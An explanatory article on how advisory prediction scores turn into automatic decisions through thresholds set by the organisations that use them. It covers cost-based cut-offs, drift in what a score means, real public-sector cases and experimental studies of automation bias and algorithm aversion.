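# How AI Advice Becomes an Automatic Decision Through Thresholds Set by Its Users

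## What separates advice from a decision?

Banks, hospitals, employers and government agencies use predictive software to help decide who gets a loan, a bed, an interview or a welfare payment. Vendors sell much of this software as decision support, which means it produces a score, flag or recommendation that a member of staff weighs with the rest of the file before deciding. In automated decision-making, the output takes effect without anyone weighing it. The same product can be used either way, so an organisation that bought it for advice can end up making automatic decisions without altering the product, and often without telling anyone.

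A hypothetical benefits agency buys a model that reads each claim and returns a fraud probability between 0 and 1. The product guide describes the score as "for caseworker review", and for a year the agency uses it that way. Caseworkers see the score on screen next to the claimant's wage records, address history and letters, then decide whether to pay, ask questions or stop the claim. When the backlog grows, the agency sets its case-management system to stop payment on any claim that scores 0.80 or higher and send the claimant a standard letter. From then on, a caseworker opens such a file only if the claimant writes back.

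The company that built the model is the *developer*, and the agency that applies it to real claims is the *deployer*. The fraud probability is an *advisory output* because the developer intends a person to weigh it with other information. The figure of 0.80 is a *threshold*, or cut-off, at which the agency starts to treat claims differently. Setting it higher or lower changes how many honest claimants it catches, but a threshold does not have to stop anyone's payment. The agency could have used 0.80 to choose which files a senior caseworker reads first. Instead, it built a *gate*, a point where the output alone determines what happens next to a case, so a claim at 0.81 loses its payment whatever the wage records show.

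In the first year, a caseworker who read the file and paid a claim scored at 0.90 was making an *override*, a human decision that departs from the output's recommendation. A probability is not strictly a recommendation, but nearly all caseworkers would read 0.90 as a suggestion to stop. If the agency had never changed its software, and caseworkers still pressed "stop" or "pay" on every claim but decided nearly all of them by the score alone, that would be *de facto automation*, in which the human decision is only a formality.

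### Levels of automation

Engineers were grading the division of work between people and computers long before anyone scored benefit claims. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), Sheridan and Verplank studied operators who remotely control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Their ten-step scale became the standard. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens restated it in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), and their version is paraphrased below.

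| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person does everything |
| 2 | Lays out all the options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
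| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its program calls for it |
| 10 | Acts entirely without the person |

The 2000 paper also divided a task into four functions, each with its own level: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In the benefits agency's first year, the model did a lot of analysis and hardly any choosing. If the screen had also said "suggest stopping payment", choosing would have been at level 4. After the change, choosing and carrying out are both at level 7 if caseworkers receive a daily list of stopped claims, and at level 8 if they have to look for that information themselves. The model does the same work as before, but a line in the agency's settings now chooses the action and the payment system carries it out, so the developer can truthfully say that its product only analyses claims.

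The scale fits this case less well in two respects. Its "person" is the operator, which made sense for undersea vehicles. But a benefits decision also involves a claimant, and no level covers what the claimant learns. A system that informs every caseworker of every stop reaches level 7 even if the claimants hear nothing. The levels also describe what designers permit a system to do, which may differ from how caseworkers use it. A system that stops no payment until a caseworker presses "approve" is at level 5, but if the caseworker approves every stop within four seconds, claimants are about as well off as they would be at level 7.

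### How advice turns into a gate

A software rule is the simplest way to turn advice into a decision. In the invented agency, a manager with a six-week backlog files a change request, and a contractor takes an afternoon to add the condition "0.80 or higher, stop payment".

In December 2020, California's Employment Development Department (EDD), which pays unemployment insurance, hired a fraud consultant to review nearly 10 million pandemic claims. The consultant was almost certainly Thomson Reuters, since EDD's reply in the California State Auditor's *Employment Development Department* mentions a contract with that company, in the same month, to review its data for fraud. California's Legislative Analyst's Office reported in 2022 that the consultant flagged 1.1 million of the claims as potentially fraudulent. Such a flag is a reason to look at a claim, but EDD treated it as sufficient to stop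 payment. It gave the workers no warning, and they then had to verify their identity or lose their accounts. About 600,000 of the claims proved legitimate, and those workers went several weeks without payment.

An agency can also create a gate by removing a person from the process. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, matches child benefit records against airline data held by the Home Office, the interior ministry, to find claimants who have moved abroad. This data matching involves no AI score, but the sequence of events closely resembles that at the invented agency. According to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), HMRC knew that the travel data could not establish residency on their own, partly because a booking does not prove a departure. Before suspending any payment in a 2024 pilot, experienced staff therefore checked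 PAYE, the payroll tax system, for signs that the claimant still worked in the UK. This check removed 12% of the matches.

When HMRC expanded the scheme in August 2025, it dropped that upfront payroll check. In a written answer to the UK Parliament (2025), a minister explained that HMRC had left it out of about 23,500 enquiries "in order to streamline the process". The auditors, however, heard that HMRC could not get the experienced staff it had planned on, so it used temporary staff, judged the check too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the enquiry. Some other early checks remained, but a match now led to a suspended payment with much less checking in between.

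HMRC confirmed that 38% of the matches it investigated in this rollout were ineligible, compared with 54% in the pilot. The National Audit Office cautions that the two figures are hard to compare, and HMRC attributes the drop to its later decision to let people confirm their eligibility by telephone. HMRC had already suspended payment on the 59% of rollout cases that it then either confirmed as eligible or dropped after a late payroll check.

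A rule for staff can make the software's advice harder to reject without changing the software. Suppose the invented agency's caseworkers keep both buttons, but a manager sets a target of 60 claims a day and requires a written justification for paying a claim scored above 0.80, but not for stopping it. Sixty claims in a seven-and-a-half-hour day leave seven and a half minutes for each. If the justification takes twenty minutes to write, one override uses up the time for almost three other claims, and a caseworker who writes one to pay an honest claimant misses the target.

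The UK Home Office may have built a milder version of this into Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), a tool that recommends cases to officials for action. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment*, which draws on documents the campaign group obtained after a year of freedom-of-information requests, reports that officials must explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one. They also have longer to revise a rejection than an acceptance.

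The Home Office describes IPIC very differently. It told the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator for data protection and freedom of information, that IPIC only helps to pick which case to take up next, that the department sets no targets for accepting or rejecting recommendations, and that it encourages staff to reject unsuitable ones. An accepted recommendation has no effect until someone enters the action in a separate casework system. The ICO accepted this account in its *Decision notice* (2024), but it was ruling on which documents the Home Office could withhold, so the notice is weak evidence of how caseworkers behave. Privacy International has since challenged the tool itself in its *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* (August 2025). Both descriptions could be accurate, because an office can set no targets and still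 make rejecting a recommendation slower than accepting it. The share of recommendations that officials reject, and the time they spend on each, would be better evidence than either side's account of the design.

Between 2014 and 2019, an algorithm in Poland's employment offices sorted jobseekers into three categories that determined how much support they received. Advisers could change the category, but the European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy regulator for EU institutions, reports in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that excessive workloads and poor training kept them from intervening effectively. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records, staff were under pressure from performance targets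 that rewarded the number of debt notices. They were formally responsible for validating the notices, but many processed them without proper review.

Staff can fall into the habit of following a score even if no manager tells them to. Suppose the invented agency sets no target and asks for no justification. A new caseworker reads every high-scoring file closely and finds that the score is usually right. After some months, the caseworker starts to skim. A colleague pays a claim scored at 0.91 that turns out to be fraudulent, and others in the office hear about it. By the end of the year, staff have stopped 496 of the last 500 claims above 0.80.

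Police in Durham, in the north of England, may have moved partway from taking advice to making automatic decisions. From 2017 they used the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers still decided between custody and rehabilitation, but the EDPS reports that in practice they frequently followed the tool. Frequent agreement alone does not prove deference, because officers who weigh each case carefully will still often agree with a tool that is often right. Similarly, stopping 496 claims out of 500 would be unremarkable if those 496 were fraudulent. A better test is whether people follow the output when it is wrong and the file shows the error, which is why researchers plant errors in experiments on whether people check advice.

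The EDPS borrows the term "quasi-automation", which Wagner used in 2019, for arrangements like these. It proposes a working rule that where staff rely heavily on recommendations, the deployer should presume that the system is operating automatically and supervise it accordingly. The EDPS says its paper offers no legal interpretation, and courts and regulators apply their own tests. The rule seems sound for managers, because they can apply it without proving how each caseworker reached a decision.

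These routes also lead to one another. Once caseworkers agree with the score 99 times in 100, a manager can reasonably ask why the agency pays them to approve it. Replacing their approval with a software rule then seems to save a little money without affecting results. But the manager may be wrong, because if caseworkers agreed out of habit, the 99% reflects how rarely they checked the score and is little evidence that the score is accurate.

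### Why the change can be silent

A shift from advice to gate is silent when outsiders can't detect it from the information they normally receive. In the invented agency, the model's version number stays the same, the product guide still has the phrase "for caseworker review", and the staff still have "reviewer" in their job titles. The developer's servers receive the same kinds of claims and return the same kinds of scores. The 0.80 threshold is set in the agency's case-management system, where the developer has no login. A claimant gets a letter stating that payment has stopped, but it doesn't mention a score or whether anyone opened the file.

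People inside the organisation may not think the change is worth reporting either. HMRC designed the pilot on the understanding that the Home Office's travel data needed a further check. The payroll check was the main one, but HMRC's staff agreed at an operational level to drop it. The National Audit Office found that no single senior official owned the scheme and that HMRC made no formal risk assessment of the decision. HMRC also had no duty to notify the Home Office of the change.

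Sometimes the deployer does not know how the system works. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US campaign group, complained to the Federal Trade Commission about Fraud Detect, the Thomson Reuters product for screening benefit claims. According to EPIC, most contracts leave the company in control of the source code, proprietary data and operation, so agencies often did not know how the system generated its alerts. As the complainant, EPIC is not a neutral source, but EDD's *Fraud Tools Assessment* (2023) lends its account some support. Three years after bringing in Thomson Reuters, the California department was still planning to identify the "constraints and limitations" in what the company had told it about its algorithms and business rules. The same assessment describes the two organisations calibrating rules together and configuring the tool to EDD's requirements. A developer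 that works this closely with its customer cannot easily claim not to know how the customer uses the output, so the invented developer's lack of access is not typical of every contract.

Official statistics can also hide a gate. California's Legislature ordered EDD to report how many workers it found ineligible, and EDD reported 705,000 denied or disqualified claims. The LAO found that over the same period EDD had also disqualified 3.4 million claims because it had not received or processed requested information. EDD left these out because it interpreted "found ineligible" to exclude procedural failures. Those disqualifications did not come from fraud scores, but a worker whose payments stop after a flag and who then misses the deadline for proving identity could easily be left out of the count in the same way.

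People can dispute automation more easily when it is openly declared, even when it does just as much damage. In 2020 the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The algorithm was openly part of the policy, so people could dispute its use. The benefits agency could likewise publish its rule, tell the developer about it, and state on each letter that software stopped the payment and how to reach a person who can restart it. Payments would still stop for every claim scoring 0.80 or above, but the developer could object that it never tested the model for that use, an auditor could ask how many of the stopped claims were honest, and a claimant would know to ask for someone to read the file.

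## How does a threshold turn a score into a decision?

Choosing a threshold is a separate job from building the model that produces the score. *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, from the manual for scikit-learn, a widely used programming library, illustrates this with a weather forecast. Estimating the chance of rain is a statistical problem, while choosing whether to take an umbrella is a decision. Two people who trust the same forecast can sensibly decide differently because one minds getting wet more.

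### The cost rule

To find the right cut-off, the benefits agency needs scores that it can read as probabilities. A model has good *calibration* if its probabilities match how often the predicted outcome occurs. For example, about one in ten of the claims it scores at 0.10 turns out to be fraudulent. Brom (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, points out that calibration describes groups of cases. A caseworker can't use it to identify which of the ten claims is fraudulent.

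The agency can make two mistakes. It can act on an honest claim, which is a false alarm and costs C_FA, or leave a fraudulent claim alone, which is a miss and costs C_miss. Both figures are extra costs, compared with handling the same claim correctly. If a claim has probability p of being fraudulent, acting on it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FA, and leaving it alone has an expected cost of p × C_miss. The agency should therefore act when

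p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_FA

Adding p × C_FA to both sides gives p × (C_FA + C_miss) > C_FA, and dividing by the bracket gives

p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss)

The fraction on the right is the cut-off. It depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so doubling both leaves it unchanged. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives a general version that also assigns costs to the two correct decisions, and notes that costs can be wasted time or illness as well as money. The idea is much older than machine learning. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) takes its cost model from a 1922 paper by Ångström.

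Suppose that a flag sends the claim to a caseworker for a fifteen-minute review, and count the harm of an unnecessary review as 1. If a missed fraud is 19 times as bad, the right cut-off is 1 / (1 + 19), or 0.05. Now suppose the agency has the system refuse flagged claims outright. A false alarm then takes weeks of income from an honest person, who has to appeal to get it back. If that is as bad as a missed fraud, its harm is also 19, and the right cut-off rises tenfold to 19 / (19 + 19), or 0.50, even though the model hasn't changed.

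An agency that starts refusing flagged claims automatically instead of reviewing them, but keeps the old cut-off, will refuse many claims it should have paid. Suppose 100 claims score 0.10, and 10 are fraudulent and 90 honest. Reviewing them all is worthwhile because it uses 90 units on honest claims and avoids 190 units of fraud. Refusing them all avoids the same 190 units but does 1,710 units of harm.

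Medicine has the same problem. In *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019) calculate a cut-off for ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. They put the harm of a missed cancer at 95, of a cancer found and treated at 15, and of unneeded surgery at 5. Treating a cancer therefore reduces the harm by 80, and the cut-off is 5 / (5 + 80), about 6%. A cut-off of 31% produced the fewest errors in their data, but it missed 12% of cancers, compared with 2% at the lower cut-off. They add that operating would normally need a higher cut-off than sending the patient for a scan, and that the cut-off is not part of the model.

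The figure of 0.50 applies only if the agency must either refuse a claim or pay it. If it can also ask for a review, automatic refusal needs much stronger evidence. In Brom's version of the rule, software should act alone only when its confidence exceeds 1 minus the ratio of the cost of a review to the cost of a wrong action. If a review costs 1 and a wrong action costs 19, the threshold is about 0.95. The agency would refuse claims above 0.95, pay those below 0.05 and send the rest to a caseworker. Lenders use a similar *review band* for borderline applications.

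This assumes that the caseworker reads the file and clears the honest claimant. If the caseworker approves every flag without reading the file, a false alarm costs 19 again, and a cut-off of 0.05 is as wrong as it would be in a fully automatic system.

### Ten thousand claims

Suppose the agency receives 10,000 claims, of which 200 are fraudulent and 9,800 are honest. The *base rate* of fraud is 2%. At the lower of two cut-offs, the model flags 80% of the fraudulent claims (its sensitivity) and does not flag 90% of the honest ones (its specificity). It flags 160 fraudulent claims and 980 honest ones, so 14% of its 1,140 flags are correct. That share is the *positive predictive value*. At the higher cut-off, sensitivity falls to 50% and specificity rises to 98%. The model flags 296 claims, and 34% of those flags are correct.

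| | Lower cut-off | Higher cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims flagged | 160 | 100 |
| Fraudulent claims missed | 40 | 100 |
| Honest claims flagged | 980 | 196 |
| Honest claims left alone | 8,820 | 9,604 |
| Positive predictive value | 14% | 34% |
| Cost of errors if a flag means review | 1,740 | 2,096 |
| Cost of errors if a flag means refusal | 19,380 | 5,624 |

A model that leaves 90% of honest claims alone can still be wrong in six flags out of seven, because honest claims outnumber fraudulent ones by 49 to 1. *Automation Bias* (Gadala, 2017) repeats a more extreme example from Parasuraman, in which a detector catches 99% of real events and gives a false alarm in 1% of other cases. Because the event occurs only once in a thousand cases, just one alarm in eleven is real.

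If flagged claims go to review, each wrong flag takes fifteen minutes of a caseworker's time, and the claimant may never know about it. At the lower cut-off, reviewing the 980 wrong flags takes 245 hours. If flagged claims are refused instead, each wrong flag leaves an honest person without payment until an appeal succeeds, and the lower cut-off does this to one honest claimant in ten.

The last two rows of the table count each miss as a loss of 19 units, and each wrong flag as a loss of 1 unit when the model gives advice or 19 when it acts as a gate. An agency that paid every claim without the model would lose 3,800 units (200 fraudulent claims × 19). Using the model as advice leads to a smaller loss than that at both cut-offs, especially the lower one, but using it as a gate leads to a larger loss at both. When refusing an honest claim is as bad as paying a fraudulent one, refusals do more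 good than harm only if over half of them are right. At both cut-offs, well under half are right, though a higher cut-off might bring the share above half.

The claims between the two cut-offs account for much of the difference. Of these 844 claims, 60 are fraudulent, or about 7%. That rate is high enough to justify a fifteen-minute review but far too low for stopping anyone's payment.

### How organisations choose a cut-off

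Some deployers choose a threshold by expected cost, and the result depends on whose costs they count. Elkan calculates the bank's costs and gains from a card payment. Refusing a legitimate purchase costs the bank $20 by annoying the customer, refusing a fraudulent one gains it $20, approving a legitimate one earns it 2% of the price, and approving a fraudulent one loses it the whole price. The bank should therefore refuse a $1,000 purchase once the chance of fraud passes about 4%, although nearly all customers at that level of risk are legitimate. For a $50 purchase, the threshold is about 23%. The $20 counts only the bank's loss from annoying a customer, and a traveller who can't pay for a hotel room might put the cost of a refusal higher.

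The benefits agency could make the same choice without noticing. If it counts only its own costs, a wrongful refusal costs it a standard letter and an occasional appeal, perhaps one unit on average. The rule then sets the cut-off for automatic refusal at 0.05, the same as for review, because the calculation leaves out the claimant's lost rent.

Staff capacity is another common basis for setting a threshold. An agency with time for 300 reviews can sort the claims by score and take the top 300, so the cut-off is the 300th claim's score. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* describes a more deliberate version, in which a clinical team compares the number of alerts, the positive predictive value and the sensitivity at several cut-offs, then picks one it can act on. *Partial VOROS* (2025) first sets limits on precision (another name for positive predictive value) and capacity,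 then uses costs to choose among the remaining cut-offs. These are sensible ways to ration staff time, especially for hospitals that have struggled with the volume of sepsis alerts, but the resulting thresholds reflect the values of whoever set the staffing budget.

A capacity limit also protects people. With 300 reviews available, the agency in the example would use a cut-off close to the higher one. Once software refuses the claims, nobody has to open the files, so the system can refuse 1,140 claims as easily as 296. A manager can then lower the cut-off to catch more fraud without overworked caseworkers complaining.

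Many cut-offs are defaults. In scikit-learn, the standard prediction function assigns a case to the positive class when its probability exceeds 0.5, unless the programmer changes this. The manual calls such built-in rules "most certainly not ideal for most use cases" and gives an insurance example where the best cut-off was around 0.02. Under the cost rule, 0.5 is right only if the two errors are equally bad. A developer who judges a model by its accuracy, the share of cases it gets right, makes the same assumption, as Flores and colleagues show. They used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences and found that accuracy was the most common measure at two of them. So even before a customer chooses a cut-off, the developer may have chosen the model as if the two errors were equally bad.

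A vendor's settings can also make the customer's priorities explicit. Stripe's *Risk setting and risk controls* lists presets that merchants can choose, such as "Maximize protection" and "Maximize revenue". Both describe the merchant's interests rather than the cardholder's.

Some thresholds are round numbers, such as the 0.80 at which the benefits agency began to stop payments. Anyone can work the rule backwards to find the values that a cut-off implies, since C_FA / C_miss equals the cut-off divided by 1 minus the cut-off. For 0.80, the ratio is 4, so the agency is acting as if wrongly stopping a payment were four times as bad as paying a fraudulent claim. The manager probably chose 0.80 because it looked high, though the ratio it implies may be defensible. *Quantifying the added value of new biomarkers* does this calculation for statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. A suggested threshold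 for treatment is a 7.5% risk of cardiovascular disease, which implies that failing to treat someone who will fall ill is about 12 times as bad as treating someone who won't. Doctors and patients can argue about whether 12 is right more easily than about whether 7.5% is.

### How a fixed cut-off changes meaning

These calculations hold only while a score of 0.80 means an 80% chance of fraud. That can change even if the agency's threshold stays the same.

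One cause is a change in the base rate. Elkan proves how a probability must change if fraud becomes rarer or more common while fraudulent claims, and honest ones, each look the same as before. In terms of odds, p / (1 − p), the new odds that a claim is fraudulent equal the old odds multiplied by the new base-rate odds and divided by the old base-rate odds. Suppose fraud falls from 2% of claims to 0.5%. A claim that still scores 0.50 now has only about a 20% chance of being fraudulent. To refuse only claims that are at least as likely to be fraudulent as honest, the agency would have to raise its cut-off from 0.50 to about 0.80. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) counts it as a great advantage of calibrated models that a deployer who knows the new base rate can calculate the new cut-off.

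The change is hard to notice. At the lower cut-off in the worked example, the fall in fraud would reduce the number of flags from 1,140 to 1,035. A manager watching the weekly totals would see a drop of less than a tenth, even though the share of flags that are right would fall from 14% to 4%.

A new population can do more damage than a change in the base rate, because the model may be worse at telling cases in that population apart. Brom tested Jev, a commercial model that chooses between options and attaches a probability to each, on short requests like those people make to a voice assistant. He used English requests to set a cut-off above which the model was supposed to be right at least 95% of the time. With the same cut-off, the model met that target in 8 of 51 other locales (combinations of language and region).

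Even if the population stays the same, a cut-off chosen from a small sample can be too low. A deployer who picks the lowest cut-off at which test accuracy reaches the target will often pick one where the model did well by chance. In Brom's evaluations, this method failed to deliver the promised accuracy in 147 of 190 cases, while a stricter statistical procedure, Learn then Test, delivered it in all of them. One cautious rule he studied requires at least 58 automatically decided test cases, all correct, to guarantee 95% accuracy, and 298 to guarantee 99%.

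The developer can also change what a score means by updating the model. Suppose the benefits agency stops payment at 0.80. Under version 1, 40 claims in 10,000 reach that score, of which 34 are fraudulent and 6 honest. The developer then releases version 2, which ranks claims better but gives higher scores overall, so that many claims that used to score around 0.60 now score around 0.85. The agency installs version 2 without changing the cut-off, and 90 claims now reach 0.80, of which 54 are fraudulent and 36 honest. Six times as many honest people lose their payments, even though the developer correctly describes version 2 as a better model in the release notes. If the agency had raised the cut-off to 0.92, version 2 would have stopped 39 fraudulent claims and 5 honest ones, better than version 1 on both counts.

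A cut-off that suits one model may not suit another. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026) compares six candidate models for deciding when an assistant should offer help. The cut-off that held false alarms to 2% was more than three times as high for some models as for others, and the models' headline scores did not predict whether a cut-off borrowed from another model would produce too many alarms or too few. Deployers may also not choose when they switch models. OpenAI's *Moderation*, the documentation for its tool that scores harmful content, warns that the company plans to upgrade the underlying model continuously and that policies built on the scores may need recalibration.

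The developer can take on part of this work. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) proposes that each release of a security model convert its raw scores to a fixed scale, on which a threshold of 0.5 always flags one harmless case in a thousand. In a test on card payments, the actual rate at 0.5 was 0.1005%, against a target of 0.1%. The test used a single model, so it did not follow customers through a series of updates. The method fixes only the false-alarm rate, so the share of flags that are right still falls if fraud becomes rarer.

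Moving the cut-off or rescaling the scores works if an update shifts the scores but keeps the cases in roughly the same order. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) found that updates often change the order too. Zhang and Yang had language models grade machine-learning research proposals, then replaced three of these judges with newer versions and kept the instructions the same. The three replacements changed 37%, 39% and 59% of the proposals in the top 30%, although some of these changes would also occur between two runs of the same version. In the worst case, the new judge gave 93% of proposals the same score, so almost any cut-off would have accepted or rejected nearly all of them together. Zhang and Yang recommend running about 200 test gradings before a new judge takes over, to determine whether the deployer can recalibrate it, must regrade everything or should not use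 it.

An update can also improve a model's overall results while harming a particular group. *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (2026) examines a hospital model that flags patients likely to need admission. In one experiment, an update that added new data raised the share of admitted patients on the alert list to 38.4%, compared with 35.9% for an ordinary retraining. But patients without laboratory results fell in the ranking, and the list missed more of them. A separate cut-off for these patients brought their catch rate back to 18.7%, nearly the 18.8% achieved by retraining, with little loss in the overall result. The catch rate for Black patients recovered less fully. It was 14.2% after retraining and 3.9% after the update, and the separate cut-off raised it only to 11.7%.

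## Do people check the advice they are given?

A low cut-off for review makes sense only if caseworkers check the claims they receive. Since the 1990s, psychologists have tested whether people check automated advice, usually by planting errors in the output of a mostly accurate aid and counting how many go unnoticed. Professionals and students both miss many of them. But people often do better with the aid than without it, and in at least one government office, staff followed a tool less often when its score was wrong.

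### The first experiments

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated aid when other available information shows it is wrong, or to miss what it fails to flag. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured both in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target in a simple flight simulator while watching gauges and a map. Half of them also had a monitoring aid that announced events and told them which button to press. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could fail and told them the gauges and map were always right.

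Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Skitka's *Automation*, the final report to NASA on this research, reports that students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (omission errors), while students without it missed 0.18. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (commission errors), although the gauges or the map contradicted every one. Even so, they responded correctly to more events overall, about 89 of the 100, compared with about 84 for students without the aid.

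In a follow-up with 144 students, Skitka tested several remedies. Three made no difference to either kind of error: adding a second crew member, printing the word "Verify" beside each instruction, and telling students that they must verify. Teaching students about the two kinds of error reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but had no effect on omissions. An agency that requires a second signature after a scandal should probably not expect it to prevent many errors.

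Mosier, Skitka and Heers found both kinds of error among airline pilots in a similar study, so the problem is not limited to students working for course credit, who may not have cared enough. The pilots also tended to "remember" seeing confirming signals that had never appeared, which makes asking staff whether they checked a poor way to find out. In their 2010 review of the field, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and that neither training nor instructions can prevent it. Skitka's training result fits this conclusion if "prevent" means "eliminate".

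### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Most of the recent experiments are in medicine, where researchers can compare a decision with a known diagnosis. One randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, took place in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Its 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o or ignore them. Half the doctors received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had deliberately added errors to the recommendations for three of the six cases.

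Doctors given sound advice scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those whose advice included errors scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 points. Their first-choice diagnoses were right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. These averages include the three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the errors lowered reasoning scores by about 28 points on the cases where they appeared. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that only about 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice was probably larger. GPT-4o is now an old model, but the researchers wrote the errors themselves, so the trial is better evidence about doctors than about the model.

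The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether bad advice is worse than none. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. They asked 259 clinicians to treat hospital patients who were struggling to breathe, with and without help from a model that scored the likelihood of three possible causes. For conditions the model got wrong, clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time without its prediction and 50% of the time with it. Everyone did the cases without AI first, so tiredness may account for some of the drop.

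The largest effect comes from a study of 27 radiologists by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. The radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologist's experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
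|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Other studies report much smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI estimate. Wrong AI advice overturned a correct first answer at a rate of about 7%, and the paper cites rates of 6% to 11% from earlier medical studies. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), a trial of AI-assisted lung pathology, only 32 of 5,264 readings (0.6%) became less accurate after the AI's help.

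Some of this gap arises because researchers divide by different totals. The lung model's displayed prediction was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 readings, so pathologists had few chances to adopt a wrong prediction. The trial counted 12 readings as harm from doing so, which is 0.2% of all readings but equal to a tenth of the wrong predictions. A hospital needs the first figure to estimate how many patients the tool will harm, and the second to judge whether its pathologists would catch an error.

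In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, a study of dermatologists by Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 questions. They then saw answers from CORA, a language model that cites medical literature, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 48 of the 736 decisions, the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong, so checking its advice could have caught an error. The physician gave up the right answer in 17 of these 48 decisions, which is over a third of them and 2% of all decisions.

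Citations seemed to affect whether physicians kept a right answer when CORA gave a wrong one. They kept it in 23 of 25 cases when they judged that none of the sources supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. These are small numbers, and the physicians rated the citations themselves, so someone already inclined to believe CORA may have read the sources more generously. Still, these physicians had looked at the evidence, as reviewers are supposed to, and it often led them to the wrong answer.

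Doctors may also be more independent at work than in experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients, in which researchers checked whether doctors had copied the chatbot's assessments into their clinical notes. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish between notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help and notes by doctors who didn't, which is good evidence against wholesale copying. But the researchers didn't plant errors, so the trial doesn't show what the doctors would have done with a wrong assessment.

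### Written reasons and rejected proposals

Many organisations ask their AI tools for reasons because they believe people can spot a bad argument if they can read it. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) tested this belief in a field experiment, reported in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*. In the experiment, 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions about whether 48 proposals should go forward. Some worked alone, some saw a language model's recommendation, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale.

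Evaluators who saw the AI's recommendations were 19% more likely to agree with them than evaluators who did not. The increase was greatest when the AI recommended rejection. When the AI also gave a rationale, evaluators followed its recommendations more often, but their decisions were no better than with the recommendation alone. Lane and colleagues suggest that people take a coherent story as a sign of sound judgement. They also found some evidence that rationales led evaluators to reject unconventional proposals with high potential.

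*AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a later account by the consultancy Okoone, appears to describe the same experiment. It reports 54% agreement without AI and about 75% with it. In the 2025 paper, both groups with AI outperformed the evaluators who worked alone. According to Okoone, however, evaluators came closer to a panel of four experts only when the AI gave its recommendation without a rationale. In both accounts, rationales made the AI more persuasive without making the decisions better.

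### When people resist

People also reject advice that is better than their own judgement. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named this *algorithm aversion* in 2015. In their experiments, people were less willing to rely on a statistical model after seeing it get some forecasts wrong, even when they had also seen it outperform a human forecaster.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, suggest that whether people defer to automated advice or resist it depends partly on the task. Research on automation bias, the tendency to defer, mostly concerns diagnosis in cockpits and hospitals, where a person could in principle find the right answer. Aversion appears mostly in forecasts of what people will do, such as how a student will perform on an MBA course, where any forecaster will often be wrong. By this reasoning, a benefits agency should worry more about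 deference, since a claim is already fraudulent or honest when the caseworker opens it. A lender's staff, who are predicting whether someone will repay, might be more inclined to question the score.

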